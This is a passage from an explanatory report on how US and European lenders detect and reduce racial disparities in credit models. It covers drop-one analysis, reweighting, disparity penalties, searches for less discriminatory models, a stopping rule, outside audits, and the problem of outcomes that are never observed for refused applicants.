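| Address deleted, model refitted | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Lenders call the systematic version of this "drop-one analysis". The developer removes a feature, refits the model, records its accuracy and disparity, then puts the feature back and moves on to the next. In the example, removing only the renting feature changes nothing, and removing only years at address leaves a gap of 0.41. Removing both would again bring the gap down to 0.30, but drop-one analysis misses this because it removes only one feature at a time.

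Drop-one analysis is still the usual remedy. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. Most of those who described a remedy named drop-one analysis as the main one, and a former regulator said that dropping or changing variables "tends to be as far as companies go". Several engineers thought drop-one analysis no longer worked for complex models.

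Many lenders also screen features before they build a model. The former regulator described green, yellow and red lists. Developers may use green features, which have a clear and defensible connection with credit, must investigate yellow ones further, and may not use red ones. Years at address would probably be yellow. These lists catch obvious proxies but can miss combinations of features that act as proxies.

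### The barrier between developers and demographic data

Measuring a disparity requires knowing or estimating applicants' race. Many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study give that information only to a compliance team, so that developers can't build race into a model. At some lenders, developers can't see the test results either. One engineer described a compliance team that told developers to change a model but could not tell them what was wrong with it. Interviewees found the resulting exchanges slow and frustrating, and some had left their jobs over them.

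A few lenders are relaxing the barrier. Some now let one team build the best model it can and then test it for disparities. Another lender gives developers an automatic tool that estimates a candidate model's disparity without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits the number of runs because a developer who tried 150 versions could infer the demographic information.

Many lenders believe that using protected data at any point in building a model risks illegal disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues disagree, but they found that this belief keeps lenders from using methods that most of their interviewees thought necessary for complex models.

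### Three ways to use group membership in training

All three methods below use past borrowers' group membership to train the model, but none needs a new applicant's group membership to produce a score.

**Reweighting** changes how much each past borrower counts. A common formula is

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

Here are the weights for the 5,000 people in the last section's proxy example, where 20% of the protected group and 14% of the comparison group defaulted.

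| Group and outcome | People | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, defaulted | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
| Protected, repaid | 800 | 1.06 | 848 |
| Comparison, defaulted | 560 | 1.09 | 608 |
| Comparison, repaid | 3,440 | 0.99 | 3,392 |

In the weighted data both groups default at 15.2%, so inferring group membership doesn't improve the model's predictions. The curve for years at address becomes flat if that feature was only a proxy for group membership, but flattens only partly if recent movers also default more often within each group.

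**A disparity penalty** changes what the software tries to minimize:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

The developer chooses λ, and the software selects the model with the lowest total of error plus λ times the gap in average predicted risk. Suppose one model has an error of 0.400 and a gap of 0.06, and another has an error of 0.404 and a gap of 0.03. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.406 and 0.407, so the software selects the first model. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.412 and 0.410, so it selects the second.

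*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes **fitting with the protected characteristic and then neutralizing it**. The developer includes group membership as a feature during training so that other features don't stand in for it. Suppose the trained model adds 0.25 to the log-odds for the protected group and nothing for the comparison group. If the protected group makes up a fifth of applicants, the average addition is 0.05. The lender then adds 0.05 to every applicant's log-odds, whatever their group.

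The other curves keep only the effects their features have within groups. If about two-thirds of the address effect is information about repayment, as in an example from the last section, the difference between recent movers and others falls from 0.32 to 0.21. The overall gap falls to about 0.43 if only the address curve changes. This gap is slightly larger than after deleting the feature and refitting, but the lender keeps a useful predictor. Pope and Sydnor report that their method can remove proxy effects and predict better than a model that excludes the contentious features.

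The neutralized model is wrong about both groups by design. It gives the protected group 0.05 where the data support 0.25, so members it scores at 20% would default about 23% of the time. Reweighting has a similar effect. A lender that adopts either method has to accept the kind of errors that Coots and colleagues' profit test exposed.

| Method | How it uses group membership | Legal objection |
|---|---|---|
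| Remove features and refit | To measure the disparity | Weak, unless the lender chooses features to favour a group |
| Search many candidates | To compare finished models | Repeated comparisons may bring race into development indirectly |
| Reweight | To decide how much each person's record counts | A default counts for less if the borrower belongs to the protected group |
| Add a penalty | To guide training | The software trades accuracy for a result defined by race or sex |
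| Fit, then neutralize | As a feature during training | The developer has put race or sex into a credit model |
| Set a different limit for each group | To make the decision | Two people with the same score get different answers |

The last method is the clearest case of disparate treatment. For the three training methods, the lender can reply that the finished model treats applicants with identical records the same way. Lenders have less reason to try that argument now that the CFPB has removed the effects test, because under the new Regulation B they gain little from reducing an unintended disparity but can still break the law by using race to do it.

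### Results on 20,000 loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* gives figures from a digital lender in southern Europe for some of these methods. The disadvantaged group was defined by ethnic and economic background, and the models did not use sensitive characteristics as features. The ratio in the table is the AIR.

| Model | AUC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
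| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighting | 0.011 lower than before | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The readable model already had a ratio of 0.67, below 0.80. Among applicants who would have repaid, it also gave the disadvantaged group favourable decisions 16.5 percentage points less often than the advantaged group. The neural network was more accurate but had an even wider disparity.

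Adversarial debiasing is a more elaborate kind of penalty. A second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalizes the first model when the second is accurate. The resulting model did better than the logistic regression on both measures, which counts against restricting lenders to readable models. But the study did not include an EBM, and a developer can reweight the training data for an EBM as easily as for any other model.

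These results come from one lender. They suggest that the first large reduction in a disparity can require little sacrifice, as the paper argues, but the results could differ for another group, portfolio or cut-off.

### Searching many candidate models

A lender that won't use group membership in training can still train many models without it and compare them afterwards. The developer varies the features, the settings and the random starting values, discards every model that falls too far below the best in accuracy, and picks the one with the smallest disparity among the rest. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lawyers at the engineer's firm were comfortable with this because the demographic data was used only to measure the results.

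The outcome depends heavily on how much accuracy the lender will give up. A few lenders in the study trained thousands of candidate models and accepted any that performed within 1–2% of the best. If the best model had an AUC of 0.80, a 1% tolerance would allow an AUC as low as 0.792. Other lenders accepted no loss, and one interviewee had worked with developers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Two interviewees thought it inconsistent to refuse any loss, and one pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

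No regulator had set a figure, so compliance and model-risk staff usually debated it case by case. Business managers made the final choice and could reject a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Lenders also had to consider many groups at once, and a model that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. In practice, most lenders tested only for race and sex.

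### When a search has gone far enough

A search like this has no natural end, because the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule, which they first published in December 2025. After each new model, the developer calculates

largest likely gain from one more model = smallest gap so far × highest likely chance of beating it

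If the developer has trained n models before the latest one and wants 95% confidence, the highest likely chance is

1 − (n / 0.05 + 1)^(−1/n)

Suppose the invented lender's best candidate has a gap of 15 percentage points in approval rates. After 113 models, n is 112, and the chance of beating that candidate is at most 6.7%. One more model would therefore narrow the gap by less than one point on average (0.15 × 0.067 = 0.01). The lender would need about 1,550 models to bring that average gain below a tenth of a point. It stops when the expected gain is worth less to it than the cost of training another model, so it must first decide how much reducing the disparity is worth.

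The rule is cautious because it assumes that any better model might have no disparity. To measure how cautious it is, Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about incomes, jobs and mortgages, using roughly $165 of computing time. Disparities often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, training another improved the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Following the rule typically meant training tens of models more than necessary, and even more with logistic regression or the mortgage data.

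Each training set came from a sample of only 3,000 people. Lenders have far more data, which makes retrained models more alike, so Hays and colleagues offer the results as an illustration. Their rule also covers only the kind of variation the developer chose. For example, comparing a thousand models that all use years at address doesn't show what a model without that feature would predict.

With an additive model, the lender may be able to calculate the smallest gap in average scores available at a given accuracy, instead of estimating what further sampling might find. If each curve consists of steps at fixed positions, the gap is a weighted sum of the steps' heights. Zhong and colleagues' ellipsoid describes approximately which heights give a good model, and a single calculation finds the point in it with the smallest weighted sum. The result is approximate and applies to average scores,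 not approval rates, so the lender would still have to check the AIR.

### Searching across types of model

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing types of model before fine-tuning any one. They trained five types on 2021 US mortgage applications to predict which ones lenders had denied. The table shows differences between Black and White applicants, in percentage points. A false positive is an approved applicant who the model predicted would be denied.

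| Model | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in share of predicted denials that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4 | 19 |
| Single decision tree | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 43 | 3 |

The random forest was the most accurate, at a little over 67%, but had by far the largest difference in false positives. Logistic regression was nearly as consistent in accuracy and had a much smaller difference in false positives. But readability doesn't explain the pattern, because a single decision tree is easy to read and did worse than nearest neighbours, which classifies an applicant by finding similar past applicants and has no formula to inspect. The random forest also had the smallest difference in the last column, so the choice of measure could reverse the ranking.

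Samad and colleagues repeated the comparison with race as a feature. Adding race often lowered the share of Black applicants the models denied, although a US lender could not use such a model. To estimate the value of the loans, they assumed that everyone the lenders had approved repaid the loan and that everyone the lenders had denied would have defaulted. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well each model copied past decisions. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing the CFPB over its new rule.

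### Showing from outside that a better model exists

Where disparate impact is still unlawful, an applicant who sues may have to search for an LDA without the lender's data. Under the usual test, once the lender has given a business reason, the claimant must show that an LDA exists (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic UDAP*).

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose an affordable way for a claimant to show that a better model exists without building it. The claimant obtains small samples of the training and test data, along with the sizes of the disputed model and its training set. The claimant then trains several small models with different disparity penalties and plots each model's error against its disparity. The lowest points form a frontier, which shows the smallest error available at each level of disparity.

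Larger models trained on more data have a better frontier. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for its shape, with seven constants that the claimant can estimate from as few as seven small models. The claimant can then enter the disputed model's size to get the frontier for models like it. If the disputed model lies well above that frontier, its owner could have reduced the gap without increasing the error.

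The formula was tested on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features. It matched the measured frontiers closely, but several different sets of constants fitted about equally well, which an opposing expert would point out. Nobody has yet tried the method on real lending data or in court. The method is designed for very large models, such as those that assess video interviews. Most credit models are small enough for a claimant to train a full-sized alternative on an ordinary computer, so in lending the main obstacle is getting the data.

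### Finding the source and checking the remedy

A lawyer at one of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study said the lender often didn't test models built from standard credit data, partly because "we're not sure what we would change". With an additive model, the compliance team can tell developers that years at address contributes 0.20 of a 0.50 gap, without revealing anyone's race, so the developers know where to start.

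Transparency may be more useful after the repair, when a validator can subtract the old curves from the new ones to see which features a penalty or a set of weights affected. A flatter address curve would show that the remedy worked as intended, but if the debt-to-income curve became flatter, a credit officer could object that the lender was now overlooking applicants' debts.

A penalty can even reverse a curve. With the other three curves unchanged, the invented lender could close its gap completely by scoring recent movers 0.48 lower than others, since −0.48 × 0.625 = −0.30. The AIR would look excellent, but the model would reward people for having moved, purely because moving is common in the protected group, and the CFPB's rule forbids deliberately using a proxy to favour a group. Anyone can see the reversed curve in an additive model, whereas a black box could spread the same adjustment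 over hundreds of interactions and the lender might never notice it.

However, a lender that considers only readable models may miss a better model. Suppose its EBM has an AUC of 0.80 and a black box reaches 0.845, as in the earlier benchmark comparison. The lender could give up 0.045 of the black box's AUC to reduce the disparity and still match the EBM's AUC. We don't know whether that would produce a smaller disparity than the best EBM's, because none of these studies ran the same search on both kinds of model. A lender can run that search on its own applications, using the black box only as a benchmark. If the black box does much better on both AUC and disparity, the lender needs a good reason to keep the readable model. It could argue that giving accurate reasons for refusals is part of the model's purpose, but that argument is weaker if the lender can validate the black box's explanations.

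### The applicants nobody lent to

Every method in this section compares accuracy, but a lender observes repayment only for the people it approved. If the invented lender deleted years at address and left the other curves unchanged, it would approve about 650 of the 1,000 protected applicants instead of 590. It has no repayment record for the extra 60, the people the change is meant to help. The new model is better than it looks if past loan officers were unfairly strict with them, and worse if the officers had noticed real risks that the features miss.

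In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a draft from October, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that missing outcomes can make a finding about an LDA wrong in either direction. They work out when a lender's current rule cannot be the best available, regardless of whether the refused applicants would have repaid. In those cases they can construct a rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They also propose a statistical test for whether an LDA exists, which assumes that applicants with the same recorded features were approved or refused for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay. They have not yet applied the construction or the test to real data.

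Lending to a few refused applicants at random would supply the missing outcomes, but some of them would default, which harms them as well as the lender. European rules contain the same conflict. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, observes that financial regulation often protects customers by having firms refuse to lend or sell to them, whereas the AI Act puts more emphasis on the danger of excluding people. A lender that approves more applicants from a disadvantaged group reduces exclusion, but it may fail to protect those customers if too many of them cannot repay.

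It is also not known how far lenders' programmes have reduced disparities. Black and colleagues asked people about their practices but did not measure the results, and they interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. The interviewees made clear that legal risk motivated the work, and they worried much more about federal examinations than about lawsuits. The lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test, so lenders may already have stopped some of the practices described.
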